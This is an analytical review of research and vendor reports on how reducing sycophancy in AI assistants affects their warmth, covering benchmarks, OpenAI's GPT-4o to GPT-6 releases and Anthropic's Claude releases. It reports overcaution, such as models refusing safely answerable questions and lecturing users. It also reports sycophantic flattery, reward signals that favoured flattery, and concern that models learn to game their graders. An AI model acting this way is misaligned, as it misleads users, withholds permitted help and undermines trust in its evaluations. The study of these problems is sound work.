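Anthropic has described a trade-off between warmth and sycophancy in its models, and users complained that GPT-5 was cold. But model releases differ in too many ways to isolate the cause. Pulipaka, Binkyte and colleagues (2026), in *FIGS*, ran a more controlled test by changing only the system prompt.

In the benchmark, another model plays a user who talks to the assistant for ten turns and keeps pressing for agreement, praise or support. A grading model scores each conversation for sycophancy and, separately, for validation failures, which are ignoring or misrepresenting the user's feelings or overriding the user's choices. There are 390 scenarios for sycophancy and 110 for validation.

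The researchers tested eight current models with an ordinary prompt and with one that told them to put accuracy first. With the accuracy prompt, sycophancy fell by 24 to 57 points in all eight models, but validation failures also rose in all of them, with a statistically significant increase in five. They then wrote a balanced prompt, which kept the rules about resisting pressure but also asked for proportionate warmth and attention to what the user had shared. The table gives the results for two of the four models tested with all three prompts.

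| Model | Prompt | Sycophancy failures | Validation failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Ordinary | 64.4% | 5.5% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Accuracy first | 7.4% | 41.8% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Balanced | 24.9% | 0.9% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Ordinary | 27.4% | 0.9% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Accuracy first | 3.1% | 15.5% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Balanced | 8.2% | At most 0.9% |

The accuracy prompt's request for a neutral tone only partly explains why it made models colder. On a smaller set of 200 scenarios, a three-sentence prompt about accuracy increased validation failures in three of four models, and a prompt that explicitly allowed warmth still increased them in two.

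With the balanced prompt, all four models became much less sycophantic without failing more often on validation. Pulipaka and colleagues tuned this prompt by hand to do well on their own scoring rules, so the result shows what is possible on this benchmark but may not hold elsewhere. The accuracy prompt reduced sycophancy by 5 to 18 points more than the balanced prompt did, so some trade-off remained.

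The accuracy prompt did not appear to make the models over-correct. One rule requires the assistant to revise its view when the user provides good evidence, and the grader found that no model broke it with either the ordinary or the accuracy prompt. But the evidence in these scenarios may have been easy to accept.

Differences between models also suggest that the link is weak. With the ordinary prompt, Grok 4.6 and GPT-6 Astra had similar sycophancy failure rates (26.2% and 27.4%), but Grok failed on validation in 26.4% of the scenarios and Astra in 0.9%.

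Instead of prompting models, Shi and colleagues fine-tuned them on 4,803 examples. The replies in these examples were firm when the prompt invited sycophancy, warm when the person sought emotional support, and direct when the question was about mathematics. The share of non-sycophantic answers rose from 3.7% to 9.6% in Llama, from 6.4% to 7.9% in Qwen3 and from 4.3% to 5.6% in DeepSeek. Llama improved on all six empathy measures and DeepSeek on four, but Qwen3 got worse on five.

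So training can reduce sycophancy without making a model less empathetic, at least when the data include warm replies. But the reduction was small, and all three models still gave sycophantic answers more than 90% of the time. No one appears to have published an experiment in which training greatly reduced a finished assistant's sycophancy and people rated its warmth before and after.

### What users miss when a model stops agreeing

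User ratings are a poor substitute for such an experiment because people may miss the agreement rather than the warmth. Cheng and colleagues separated the two in a study of 804 people, included in the 2026 version of their work in *Science*. Participants imagined being in a personal conflict in which an online community had judged them to be in the wrong. Each read a reply that either took their side or criticized them, in either a neutral tone or the tone of a close friend. Cheng and colleagues used GPT-4o to rewrite the replies in the friendly tone without changing their content.

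Participants preferred replies that took their side, and were 13% more willing to use the model again after reading one. Tone had no significant effect on rated quality or on willingness to use the model again. It affected only moral trust, meaning belief in the model's integrity, where a friendly tone reduced the advantage of the sycophantic replies. Removing sycophancy may therefore lower user satisfaction even if the model stays just as warm, and making the model warmer may not restore it.

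The study compares only approval and disapproval, so it probably overstates the downside of a more moderate change. In *Sycophancy Through a Five-Level AI Response Validation Framework*, Yu and Rau (2026) had 1,003 people rate replies ranging from critical, through neutral and politely supportive, to effusive. Trust and perceived competence were highest in the middle of the range. Moving from effusive praise to moderate support might therefore increase trust, while moving to criticism would reduce it. Tone and agreement changed together across the five levels, so their study can't show which one users were responding to.

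### Competing aims or separate skills

One reading of these results is that warmth and candor compete. Ibrahim and colleagues point out that people soften hard truths and tell white lies to protect relationships. Even a kindly phrased correction can hurt, so a model that gives more weight to the user's feelings has more reason to withhold one. The effect of sadness fits this reading, as does the part of the trade-off that remained under Pulipaka and colleagues' balanced prompt.

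On the other reading, which Ibrahim and colleagues also consider, warmth and candor are separate skills that ordinary training data happen to tie together. In human conversations, warm words often accompany agreement, and human raters may reward warmth over correctness. A model trained to be warmer would then also learn to agree more. If models have already learned this association, that could explain why even asking for warmth in a system prompt increases errors.

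*Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) provides some evidence that training examples can change emotional validation separately from other accommodation. It measured both at different stages of training SmolLM3-3B. Between an intermediate stage and supervised fine-tuning, the share of replies to open-ended questions that validated the user's emotions rose from 18.9% to 80.9%, while the share that accepted the user's framing rose from 82.7% to 91.3%. The second figure had much less room to rise, but at the intermediate stage the model already accepted most users' framing while seldom validating their feelings, so the two behaviors can occur at different rates in the same model.

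Li and colleagues combine parts of both readings in *When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy*. They describe sycophancy as a boundary failure between social alignment, which includes politeness and empathy, and epistemic integrity, which includes accuracy and a willingness to correct the user. These aims usually agree, but they conflict when keeping the user happy would mean leaving a mistake uncorrected.

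In one example, a user complains that an advisor is overreacting and asks for confirmation that a paper's introduction is ready for a top conference. One reply mentions the introduction's strengths but suggests checking whether it anticipates reviewers' concerns. The other says that the advisor is too cautious and that the introduction needs little revision. Both replies are supportive, but only the second is sycophantic, because it replaces a reasonable doubt with unfounded certainty.

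By this definition, a developer can remove all sycophancy and leave appropriate warmth intact, but whether a given training method does so has to be tested. The boundary between the two is also hard to apply consistently. When three people used the definition to label 48 examples, their agreement on the final label was 0.67, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. If a grader labels some appropriate warmth as sycophancy, a model trained on its scores will become colder than necessary.

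The most direct test of the two readings would be to train a model on warm replies that agree with users when they are right and correct them when they are wrong. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest a similar approach, using skilled therapists' replies as examples of warm but honest disagreement. If the link between warmth and sycophancy comes from ordinary training data, such a model should be warmer without being more sycophantic. If warmth and honesty compete, it should still hesitate to correct a sad user.

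## OpenAI's releases from GPT-4o onward

In April 2025, OpenAI accidentally made GPT-4o, then its most widely used model, much more sycophantic. OpenAI trained the next model, GPT-5, to be less so, and many users found GPT-5 cold. A later update made GPT-5 warmer, and OpenAI reported no rise in sycophancy. The coldness may have been a side effect of the training against sycophancy, but OpenAI also changed much else in GPT-5 that could have caused it.

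### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI finished rolling out the update on April 25. In its *Model Release Notes*, it promised "subtle changes" to how the model responds, but users soon shared screenshots of fawning replies. One user, according to *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, had invented a dilemma about diverting a runaway trolley into cows to save a toaster. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI wrote that the model had also validated doubts, fueled anger and urged impulsive actions.

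OpenAI's first account, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, blamed too much focus on short-term feedback. The second explained how this focus affected training. OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals at once, such as whether a reply is correct, helpful, safe and popular with users. The April update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check".

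A simplified example shows how that could happen. Suppose there are only two signals, and *w* is the weight on user ratings:

**reward = (1 − w) × primary score + w × user rating**

A candid reply has a primary score of 8 and a user rating of 5, while a flattering one has a primary score of 6 and a user rating of 9.

| Weight on user ratings (invented numbers) | Reward for candid reply | Reward for flattering reply |
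|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 7.4 | 6.6 |
| 0.4 | 6.8 | 7.2 |

Training favors flattery once *w* exceeds one-third. If two changes each added 0.2 to *w*, training would still favor the candid reply with either change alone, but not with both. OpenAI suspects that the changes in the update combined in a similar way, because each had looked beneficial when tested individually. The other changes included better use of memory and fresher data. OpenAI had seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases, but had no evidence that it did so broadly.

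Flattery, validation and encouragement of rash decisions all increased at once. A single tendency to please users could explain this, but so could a reward for approval, which would strengthen every behavior that earns approval even if those behaviors have separate causes inside the model.

OpenAI's checks before launch did not stop the update.

| Check | Result | Why it missed the problem |
|---|---|---|
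| Automated tests on fixed prompts | Generally good | None specifically tracked sycophancy |
| Hands-on testing by experts | Some felt that the model was slightly off | OpenAI had not asked them to look for sycophancy |
| Trial with a small number of users | Users seemed to like the model | The trial measured approval, which flattery can raise |

The user trial had the same weakness as the new reward signal, since both relied partly on thumbs-up ratings. OpenAI later said it had made "the wrong call" in trusting the positive results over the testers' unease.

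OpenAI also runs safety tests that can block a launch, which mostly cover direct harm by malicious users. The update evidently passed them, so the large rise in sycophancy doesn't seem to have caused an obvious failure to refuse harmful requests. Wang et al. and Tang et al. likewise found only a weak link between sycophancy and direct refusal, although OpenAI's two accounts include no safety scores.

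Late on Sunday, April 27, OpenAI changed the system prompt to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. It promised to add sycophancy tests to its launch process and to treat problems with a model's personality as a reason to block a launch.

### How OpenAI trained GPT-5 against sycophancy

GPT-5 launched on August 7, 2025, with two main models. The faster one, gpt-5-main, replaced GPT-4o, while gpt-5-thinking reasons at length before it answers.

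To reduce sycophancy in GPT-5, OpenAI scored the model's replies in conversations resembling real use for sycophancy and used the scores as a reward in training, according to the *GPT-5 System Card* (2025). In *Introducing GPT-5* (2025), OpenAI adds that it trained the model not to agree in examples that would normally lead to over-agreement. It chose training because changes to a system prompt, though easy to make, have a more limited effect.

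OpenAI doesn't say whether the score treats false agreement, praise and emotional validation separately, or whether the examples include users who are right. Without those details, outsiders can't judge the risk of coldness or over-correction. The system card's section on sycophancy includes no test of whether the model revises its answers in response to evidence.

The table compares gpt-5-main with the most recent version of GPT-4o. For the jailbreak tests, OpenAI counted the replies that stayed within its rules.

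| Test | GPT-4o | gpt-5-main |
|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy score on fixed prompts (lower is better) | 0.145 | 0.052 |
| Safe replies to jailbreaks, nonviolent crime | 93.7% | 93.4% |
| Safe replies to jailbreaks, violence | 95.5% | 94.8% |
| Safe replies to jailbreaks, abuse, disinformation and hate | 98.1% | 97.8% |
| Safe replies to jailbreaks, sexual content | 96.1% | 96.7% |

The sycophancy score fell by 64%, and gpt-5-thinking scored lower still, at 0.040. The launch post reports the same result as a drop from 14.5% to less than 6% of replies to prompts designed to elicit sycophancy. In early trials with real users, OpenAI found that sycophantic replies from gpt-5-main were 69% less common for free users and 75% less common for paying users.

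The trials with real users are useful because they sampled replies at random instead of relying on prompts chosen in advance. But OpenAI doesn't specify whether it used the same kind of grader in training and testing. If it did, the model may partly have learned to avoid what that grader detects. *GPT-5s Are Alive*, a LessWrong post, raises this worry. Its author welcomes the improvement but fears that training against visible sycophancy will eventually produce a subtler kind that users don't recognize.

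gpt-5-main's jailbreak results differed from GPT-4o's by at most 0.7 percentage points, with three lower and one higher. If a single eagerness to please caused both sycophancy and compliance with harmful requests, the less sycophantic gpt-5-main should have been noticeably safer. On difficult conversations modeled on real use, it did significantly better than GPT-4o on two kinds of requests for help with illegal activity, but significantly worse on threatening hate and sexual exploitation.

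These mixed results are consistent with sycophancy being a separable factor, but OpenAI had also changed how it trained refusal. Earlier models learned either to comply with a request or to refuse it. The new method, called safe completions, trains the model to give the most helpful answer the safety rules allow, which may be partial. OpenAI credits this method with the improvement on illegal activity and with fewer needless refusals. Safe completions could therefore have hidden an increase in refusals caused by the training against sycophancy.

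OpenAI wrote in its GPT-5 launch post that reducing sycophancy can sometimes lower user satisfaction, but that the model had cut sycophancy by more than half "while also delivering other measurable gains". It did not publish satisfaction figures, so readers can't tell whether satisfaction fell or whether other improvements made up for a loss.

### Complaints about coldness and a warmer GPT-5

Many users disliked the change. Search Engine Journal's *OpenAI Updates GPT-5 To Make It Warmer And Friendlier* reports that GPT-5 was seen as formal, distant and detached. One user quoted there missed GPT-4o's "emotional resonance" and its ability to "read the room".

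OpenAI responded in August 2025 with an update that it called warmer and friendlier. In its announcement, which a developer copied into the forum thread *Mob Rule and Sycophancy*, OpenAI said that users would notice small touches such as "Good question" or "Great start" but not flattery. It also said that internal tests showed "no rise in sycophancy compared to the previous GPT-5 personality".

If that is right, OpenAI restored some warmth without restoring sycophancy, which would support separability. It would also agree with Pulipaka and colleagues' experiment, in which a balanced system prompt kept models warm and still made them much less sycophantic. But OpenAI gave no scores, did not describe the tests and did not say how much warmer the model had become. It described the changes as subtle, so any effect on sycophancy might have been too small for the tests to detect.

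The examples also show why the definition matters. "Good question" is sycophantic praise if the model writes it regardless of the question's quality. A developer in the forum thread complained that "Great question!" had started to appear in replies. If OpenAI's tests ignored brief compliments like this, sycophantic praise could have become more common without affecting the result.

Some users did not want more warmth. The same developer had grown attached to the original model and valued its "clinical" manner for work. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI just made GPT-5 'warmer and friendlier' with a big personality update* reported many objections to the update.

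GPT-5's optional personalities give a little more evidence that tone can vary independently of sycophancy. At launch, OpenAI offered Cynic, Robot, Listener and Nerd, which ranged from concise and professional to thoughtful and supportive. OpenAI wrote that all four met or exceeded its internal standard for reducing sycophancy, so a supportive style and a sarcastic one can both meet the same standard. But OpenAI reported only that they met it, so the supportive one could still have been more sycophantic.

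GPT-5 scored low on sycophancy, but some of its replies in emotional conversations still fell short of OpenAI's standards. In October 2025, OpenAI updated the model with help from more than 170 mental health experts. According to the *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card*, the update reduced the number of such replies by 65–80%. OpenAI had created new tests for these conversations, including one for emotional reliance on the model.

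### Tone and refusals from GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.5

OpenAI kept adjusting the tone of ChatGPT's everyday models. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI's GPT-5.1 model gets a personality makeover and superior reasoning skills* (2025) reports the first change in the table, and OpenAI's release notes report the others.

| Date | Model | Change that OpenAI described |
|---|---|---|
| November 2025 | GPT-5.1 Instant | Warmer than GPT-5 |
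| January 2026 | GPT-5.2 Instant | More conversational, with a tone better suited to the context |
| February 2026 | GPT-5.2 Instant | More measured and grounded |
| March 2026 | GPT-5.3 Instant | Fewer dead ends, caveats and overly declarative phrases |
| May 2026 | GPT-5.5 Instant | More natural in everyday conversation, with fewer overlong replies |

The release notes give no sycophancy scores for these changes. OpenAI described the January change as an update to the personality system prompt, so the company can evidently adjust a model's tone without retraining it. A cold default tone could also come from the prompt.

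The most detailed account is *GPT-5.3 Instant* (2026), in which OpenAI wrote that the model it was replacing, GPT-5.2 Instant, sometimes refused questions it could have answered safely, and that users had found it overly cautious or preachy. When a user asked for help with trajectory calculations for long-distance archery, GPT-5.2 Instant began with a long explanation of what it could not do. GPT-5.3 Instant agreed to help and asked about the bow, the arrow and the distance.

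GPT-5.2's excessive caution and preaching are plausible side effects of training a model not to please people. OpenAI also described the model's tone as "cringe", because it could be overbearing and make unwarranted assumptions about the user's feelings. For example, when asked why someone couldn't find love in San Francisco, it began by telling the user "you're not broken". A single scale from accommodating to strict can't easily explain why a model that refused too much would also offer comfort the user hadn't asked for.

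The timing is also weak evidence that training against sycophancy didn't cause the complaints. OpenAI introduced that training with GPT-5 and reported fewer needless refusals at the time, while the complaints it cited were about a later model. However, OpenAI doesn't say whether it changed its sycophancy training between the two models.

GPT-5.3 may have become slightly less safe as it became less cautious. In the *GPT-5.3 Instant System Card* (2026), OpenAI reports that, on average, the model handled requests for disallowed content worse than GPT-5.2 but better than GPT-5.1. It did worse than GPT-5.2 on sexual content and self-harm, although OpenAI saw no increase in bad replies about self-harm in trials with real users. This looks like the familiar trade-off between refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones. The card has no sycophancy score, so it doesn't show whether sycophancy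 also changed.

One user complained of a different problem in the forum post *GPT-5.3 Instant — Sycophantic Contradiction*. The user wrote that the model sounded friendly but kept "correcting" claims the user had already qualified. This resembles over-correction in a warm tone. A single complaint can't show how common the pattern is, but it suggests that tests of warmth alone could miss over-correction.

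### GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. Its *Safety overview* (2026) reported that the model responded more safely than GPT-5.6 Sol to harmful requests and needlessly refused fewer harmless ones. Safer behavior therefore doesn't have to increase over-refusal. OpenAI also trained the model to refuse more strictly when a user has been flagged as potentially high risk, so some users may encounter extra caution by design.

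The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) doesn't mention sycophancy in its overview or in the headings of its safety, health and alignment chapters. With an ordinary prompt, the model was sycophantic in more than a quarter of the scenarios that Pulipaka and colleagues used. Those scenarios were long conversations, so the result isn't comparable with GPT-5's score of 0.052 on a different test.

OpenAI again faced complaints about the experience of using its model after it released GPT-6.2 Astra in November 2026. *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, as writing that the company has "more work ahead" to make its models "nice to work with". Mowshowitz describes user feedback as mostly negative, but the main complaint is about helpfulness rather than warmth, because the model misjudges what users want and pursues what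 an AI grader would reward.

GPT-6.2 Astra also writes more concisely by default, so OpenAI advises developers to reconsider instructions such as "be concise" (Southern, 2026, *OpenAI Publishes Prompting Guidance For GPT-6.2 Astra*). A short reply can seem blunt even if the model is no less willing to agree.

### Why the releases can't show what caused the coldness

OpenAI changed much more than the model's sycophancy when it launched GPT-5. It rewarded less sycophantic replies, introduced safe completions, worked to reduce factual errors and gave the model a less effusive style with fewer emojis. It also added a router that chose which model would answer each question. Any of these changes could have made ChatGPT seem colder, and OpenAI may have intended the style change to have that effect.

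Many complaints about GPT-5 also concerned things other than its tone. Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash* describes users whose work suffered when OpenAI removed older models without warning, and others who felt they had lost a companion. TechCentral.ie reported complaints about shorter answers, slower replies and tighter usage limits. Someone annoyed by these changes might describe the whole product as cold.

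People who post complaints are self-selected. Users most attached to GPT-4o had more reason to write than those who liked GPT-5 or didn't notice the change. For example, if 2% of 1 million users strongly dislike a change and half of them post about it, 10,000 people will complain even if most of the other users prefer the new version.

Surge AI avoided this problem with a double-blind test in which 490 paid evaluators held 850 conversations with GPT-4o and GPT-5. Such a test can show whether people in general find one model warmer, but it can't isolate the effect of the training against sycophancy because it compares two complete releases.

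To measure how GPT-5's sycophancy training affected its warmth, OpenAI would have to train a second version without the sycophancy reward or the examples of over-agreement, keep everything else the same, and publish blind ratings of both versions' warmth.

OpenAI would also need to publish its instructions for scoring sycophancy, because a score that penalized friendly language would have directly trained the model to be colder. Training a third copy with a score that covered only false agreement and undeserved praise would show whether the model still became colder.

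OpenAI could test the same copies for over-refusal, updating on evidence, and refusal with and without social pressure. For the warmer update, it would only need to publish warmth ratings and sycophancy scores for the versions before and after, with separate scores for agreement, praise and validation.

OpenAI may already have some of this evidence. In its second account of the GPT-4o episode, OpenAI said it often tests training changes individually before combining them. Results for the sycophancy reward alone would be far more informative than any comparison between GPT-4o and GPT-5, although changes can behave differently in combination, as they did in the April update.

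## Anthropic's Claude releases from the 4.5 models onward

In December 2025, Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4.5, Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5 were its least sycophantic models so far. In simulated conversations, each scored 70–85% lower than Opus 4.1, both for sycophancy and for encouraging users' delusions. The models did much worse when they continued old conversations in which Claude might already have been flattering the user. Anthropic attributed this to a trade-off between warmth and sycophancy. Its later releases provide more evidence about that trade-off, though Anthropic has changed its tests several times.

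### How the automated audit works

The 70–85% figure comes from an automated behavioral audit, which Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Opus 4.5 describes. An auditor model receives one of about 600 instructions, each outlining a potentially concerning scenario, and acts it out with the model under test. The auditor can write the user's messages and the system prompt, invent tool outputs, and rewind the conversation to try something else. A judge model then reads the transcript and scores it for more than twenty behaviors. Anthropic ran each scenario three times per model and averaged the scores. Claude Sonnet 4.5 served as both auditor and judge.

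The judge gives a single score for sycophancy, which includes unprompted excessive praise and validation of bad ideas. It scores warmth separately, as a positive attitude toward the user even when the model disagrees, so a model doesn't automatically lose warmth points for politely correcting people.

An average sycophancy score can fall by 80% because flattery became rarer, milder or both, so the drop doesn't mean that 80% fewer conversations are sycophantic. The average also includes scenarios about subjects such as sabotage, where flattery is unlikely to come up. Anthropic notes that its chart shows relative performance, not absolute rates.

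In this audit, Opus 4.5 scored higher than all earlier Claude models for warmth and for noticing subtle cues about the user's state, and lower than all of them for sycophancy. Excessive refusals rose little or not at all.

A Claude model judging other Claude models may share their blind spots. Anthropic's open-source version of the audit, Petri, reduces this problem by using auditor models from two companies and averaging the scores of three judge models, one each from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. The 4.5 models were also less sycophantic on Petri than every other leading model Anthropic tested in November 2025.

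### Changing course in an old conversation

In the audit, the model starts each conversation fresh. For a harder test, Anthropic took real conversations that users had shared through the feedback button and had the new models write the next reply, a technique called prefilling. The model treats the earlier replies as its own and tends to stay consistent with them, which makes it harder to stop flattering the user. Anthropic also used prefilling with conversations about suicide, self-harm and other mental health struggles.

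| Model | Corrected course after possible sycophancy | Replied appropriately in mental health conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Haiku 4.5 | 37% | Not reported |
| Sonnet 4.5 | 16.5% | 73% |
| Opus 4.5 | 10% | 91% |

The first column gives success rates, although some reposts present them as failure rates. Opus 4.5 failed to correct course adequately in 90% of the conversations.

Anthropic attributes the differences to how it trained the models. Haiku 4.5's training emphasized pushback, which users could find excessive or harsh. Opus 4.5 had similar training, with adjustments to make it less harsh, and Anthropic thinks these adjustments probably lowered its score.

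Opus 4.5 had the lowest sycophancy score on the audit but the worst result on the old conversations. The softer training may have made it less likely to contradict praise it appears to have given already, but doesn't seem to have made it flatter people from the start. Someone who has been told for twenty messages that their theory is brilliant will probably find even a polite correction jarring, so training a model to avoid harshness could lead it to continue the praise.

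Opus 4.5 replied appropriately in 91% of the mental health conversations, so a general inability to break with earlier replies can't explain the 10%. But the two sets of conversations differ. Anthropic says in its December report that it did not filter the sycophancy set for inappropriate replies, so some conversations may have needed little correction. The system card describes a similar but more selective test, which used 260 replies from conversations in which Claude had been sycophantic and the user seemed disconnected from reality.

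The contrast between Haiku and Opus supports a link between bluntness and resistance to sycophancy, but it isn't a controlled experiment, because the two models differ in size and many other ways. Anthropic also didn't publish a measure of how much less harsh Opus had become.

### Refusals of harmless and harmful requests

The December report also gives refusal rates for harmless questions about suicide and self-harm. Opus 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5 each refused 0.075% of them, while Haiku 4.5 and the older Opus 4.1 refused none. Large reductions in sycophancy therefore did not make the models noticeably more likely to refuse these questions.

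This check on over-refusal covers only single messages on one subject, with clearly harmless purposes such as research on suicide prevention. A model could also pass it while lecturing the user at length.

The system card describes a broader test, with harmless requests on many sensitive subjects in six languages. Opus 4.5 refused 0.23% of them, up from 0.13% for Opus 4.1. Almost all of the increase occurred when the models reasoned at length before answering, where the rate rose from 0.08% for Opus 4.1 to 0.27% for Opus 4.5. Without this reasoning, the rate hardly changed (from 0.17% to 0.18%). The extra refusals were mainly about chemical weapons, cybersecurity and human trafficking, so greater caution about dangerous subjects is a more likely cause than reduced sycophancy.

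Haiku 4.5 is also evidence against a simple link between bluntness and over-refusal. It was the model that pushed back on users most readily, yet it refused only 0.10% of the harmless requests, less than half Opus 4.5's rate.

On harmful requests, Opus 4.5 improved on Opus 4.1 much more in multi-turn conversations than in single messages. The share of safe replies to single messages rose only from 99.14% to 99.78%, as there was almost no room to improve. In simulated conversations of up to 15 turns, Opus 4.5 failed in 5% of those about deadly weapons, compared with 22% for Opus 4.1, and in none of those about violent extremism, compared with 13%. In one conversation about weapons, Opus 4.5 told the user that this was their fifth attempt to reframe the request.

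This resembles Wang and colleagues' finding that refusal improved more consistently under social pressure than for plain requests. But the persistence Anthropic describes involves gradual escalation and new justifications, not praise or disappointment. Anthropic also trains its models to refuse harmful requests, so the improvement may have nothing to do with sycophancy.

### Training on relationship guidance

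Anthropic's next detailed study, *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026), looked at how often Claude flattered people in ordinary use. It sampled 1 million conversations from March and April 2026, kept one per user, and found about 38,000 in which someone asked what they should do in their own life. A grading model then checked whether Claude was willing to push back, kept its position when challenged, gave only deserved praise and spoke frankly.

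Claude was sycophantic in 9% of conversations in which people asked for guidance, but in 25% of those about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality. Anthropic concentrated on relationships because they produced the most sycophantic conversations in total. Relationships were the topic of 12% of the conversations, so sycophantic conversations about them made up 3% of the total, or about a third of the overall 9%.

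In a typical case, Claude agreed that a user's partner was in the wrong after hearing only the user's side. In other cases, it helped users read romantic interest into ordinary friendliness.

Anthropic points to pushback as one cause. Users challenged Claude in 21% of relationship conversations, compared with an average of 15% in other areas. Claude was sycophantic in 18% of conversations with pushback and 9% of those without it. But if pushback adds 9 percentage points to the risk of sycophancy and is 6 points more common in relationship conversations, it raises their sycophancy rate by only about half a point (0.06 × 9). Most of the gap between 25% and 9% must have another cause, such as one-sided accounts, unless pushback has a much larger effect there.

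Anthropic used the patterns it had found to create training data for Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Mythos Preview:

1. It identified how users push back before Claude gives in, for example by criticizing its first assessment or supplying a flood of one-sided detail.
2. It wrote synthetic conversations about relationships that contain these patterns.
3. Claude produced two replies to each, and another copy of Claude graded how well they followed Claude's constitution, Anthropic's written account of how Claude should behave.

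Unlike the synthetic claims used to train Flan-PaLM, these scenarios have no labels for the right answer, so the result depends on the grader's judgment about questions such as whether someone's partner is being unreasonable. This may have an advantage. Under the constitution, Claude should be honest and preserve the user's autonomy as well as resist flattery, so a reply that simply contradicts the user shouldn't earn a high grade.

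Ma and colleagues found that models trained only on mistaken objections could over-correct and stop accepting good evidence. In its account, Anthropic doesn't say whether its scenarios include users whose objections are right.

To test the new models, Anthropic again had them continue real conversations in which earlier versions had been sycophantic. Opus 4.7 was sycophantic about half as often as Opus 4.6 in relationship guidance. The rate also fell for personal guidance overall, and Mythos Preview improved similarly.

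In one of Anthropic's examples, a user asked whether their text messages seemed anxious and clingy. Claude Sonnet 4.6 changed its answer when the user objected. Opus 4.7 said the messages themselves were not clingy, but pointed out that the user had described anxious thoughts earlier in the conversation. This suggests that Opus 4.7 did more than stick to its answer, since it considered what the user had revealed without adopting the user's conclusion.

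Anthropic warns that it can't say how much the new data contributed, because it had no version of the model trained without that data for comparison. The test conversations may also exaggerate the improvement, because they show the situations in which earlier models were weakest. The study doesn't report whether the new models became colder or refused more requests.

Results Anthropic published two months later suggest that the improvement did not extend to every form of sycophancy. MASK tests whether a model contradicts its own stated belief when a user or system prompt pushes it to. Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7 both did so in 9.8% of cases, according to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 5. MASK doesn't measure only sycophancy, because some of the pressure comes from instructions in the system prompt. Even so, if a single tendency to please had weakened by half, this score should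 probably have improved too.

### Sonnet 5 and the "wet blanket" score

Claude Sonnet 5, released in June 2026, shows the clearest sign of a side effect among the Claude releases. On the audit, it was markedly less sycophantic than Sonnet 4.6 but scored slightly worse on Anthropic's "wet blanket" measure of an excessively discouraging, dismissive or moralizing tone. Anthropic writes that the worse score is "potentially linked to its improvement on sycophancy".

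In early use, Anthropic's staff found Sonnet 5 less sycophantic than Sonnet 4.6, and also cooler and more reserved in personal conversations. External testers broadly agreed. Sonnet 5's warmth score in the audit did not improve, whereas Opus 4.5 had become both warmer and less sycophantic.

Both groups of testers also complained of over-refusal, though measured refusals changed only slightly at most. Sonnet 5 and Sonnet 4.6 were broadly comparable on the audit. On single harmless requests, the refusal rate rose from 0.40% to 0.59% without a system prompt, and from 0.99% to 1.54% with the one used on claude.ai, Anthropic's chat website. The increase was concentrated in questions about explosives, including questions about safety procedures and regulations. A discouraging tone may make a model seem to refuse more than it does, or the testers may have met kinds of refusal that the test doesn't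 include.

The cooler tone could also have causes other than reducing sycophancy. Anthropic found that Sonnet 5 hedged too much on factual questions. On a test of factual knowledge without web access, it declined to answer 26.6% of questions, more than any other Claude model in the comparison. It answered 26.5% wrongly, down from 35.0% for Sonnet 4.6, but it also had the lowest share of right answers. A generally more hesitant model might praise people less and discourage them more. Anthropic also flagged the second half of the model's training run as unhealthy and suggests that this may have affected the factual results, so it could have affected the tone too.

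Sonnet 5 contradicted its own beliefs on MASK in only 3.1% of cases, compared with 13.3% for Sonnet 4.6, but it usually adopted a user's false suggestion in Shapira and colleagues' tests. The tests differ in how they establish the model's beliefs and apply pressure, so a low rate on one doesn't guarantee a low rate on the other.

### Comparing the releases that followed

Anthropic changed its tests between releases, so its results don't form one continuous series. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 introduced harder safety tests in February. By June, the behavioral audit had grown from about 600 scenarios to about 1,450 and used a different auditor and judge. Anthropic warns that its audit results for Sonnet 5 are not comparable with those it published for Claude Mythos 5 earlier that month. It also added Hindi to the original six languages in its tests of single requests.

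Anthropic reran several tests on older models for the Sonnet 5 system card, so some of its results can be compared across models. The table gives results from tests run without a system prompt.

| Model | Contradicted its own belief on MASK | Refused harmless requests | Handled suicide and self-harm conversations appropriately |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.6 | 13.3% | 0.40% | 74% |
| Mythos Preview | 4.4% | 0.01% | 70% |
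| Opus 4.8 | 6.1% | 0.35% | 61% |
| Mythos 5 | 8.6% | 0.03% | 54% |
| Sonnet 5 | 3.1% | 0.59% | 63% |

Among these models, resistance to pressure doesn't predict over-refusal. Mythos Preview and Sonnet 5 resisted pressure about equally on MASK but had the lowest and highest rates, respectively, of refusing harmless requests. However, Anthropic tested the Mythos models on harmless requests only with extended reasoning, while the other models' figures average results with and without it.

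The last column is less precise, with margins of error between 9 and 14 points. The tests changed, so its much lower figures don't show a decline from the 86% that Opus 4.5 achieved in 2025. Anthropic did report some regressions in how Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 responded to people discussing suicide and self-harm. Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* criticizes Anthropic for disclosing such setbacks quietly, beneath a reassuring headline.

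The system prompt affected these conversations more than the choice of model did. With the claude.ai prompt, the share of appropriate responses rose from 58% to 96% for Fable 5 and from 63% to 90% for Sonnet 5. Both models also refused more harmless questions about suicide and self-harm with the prompt, but still only 0.45% of them. A developer can therefore improve support for vulnerable users without changing how sycophantic the underlying model is, though with a small increase in over-refusal.

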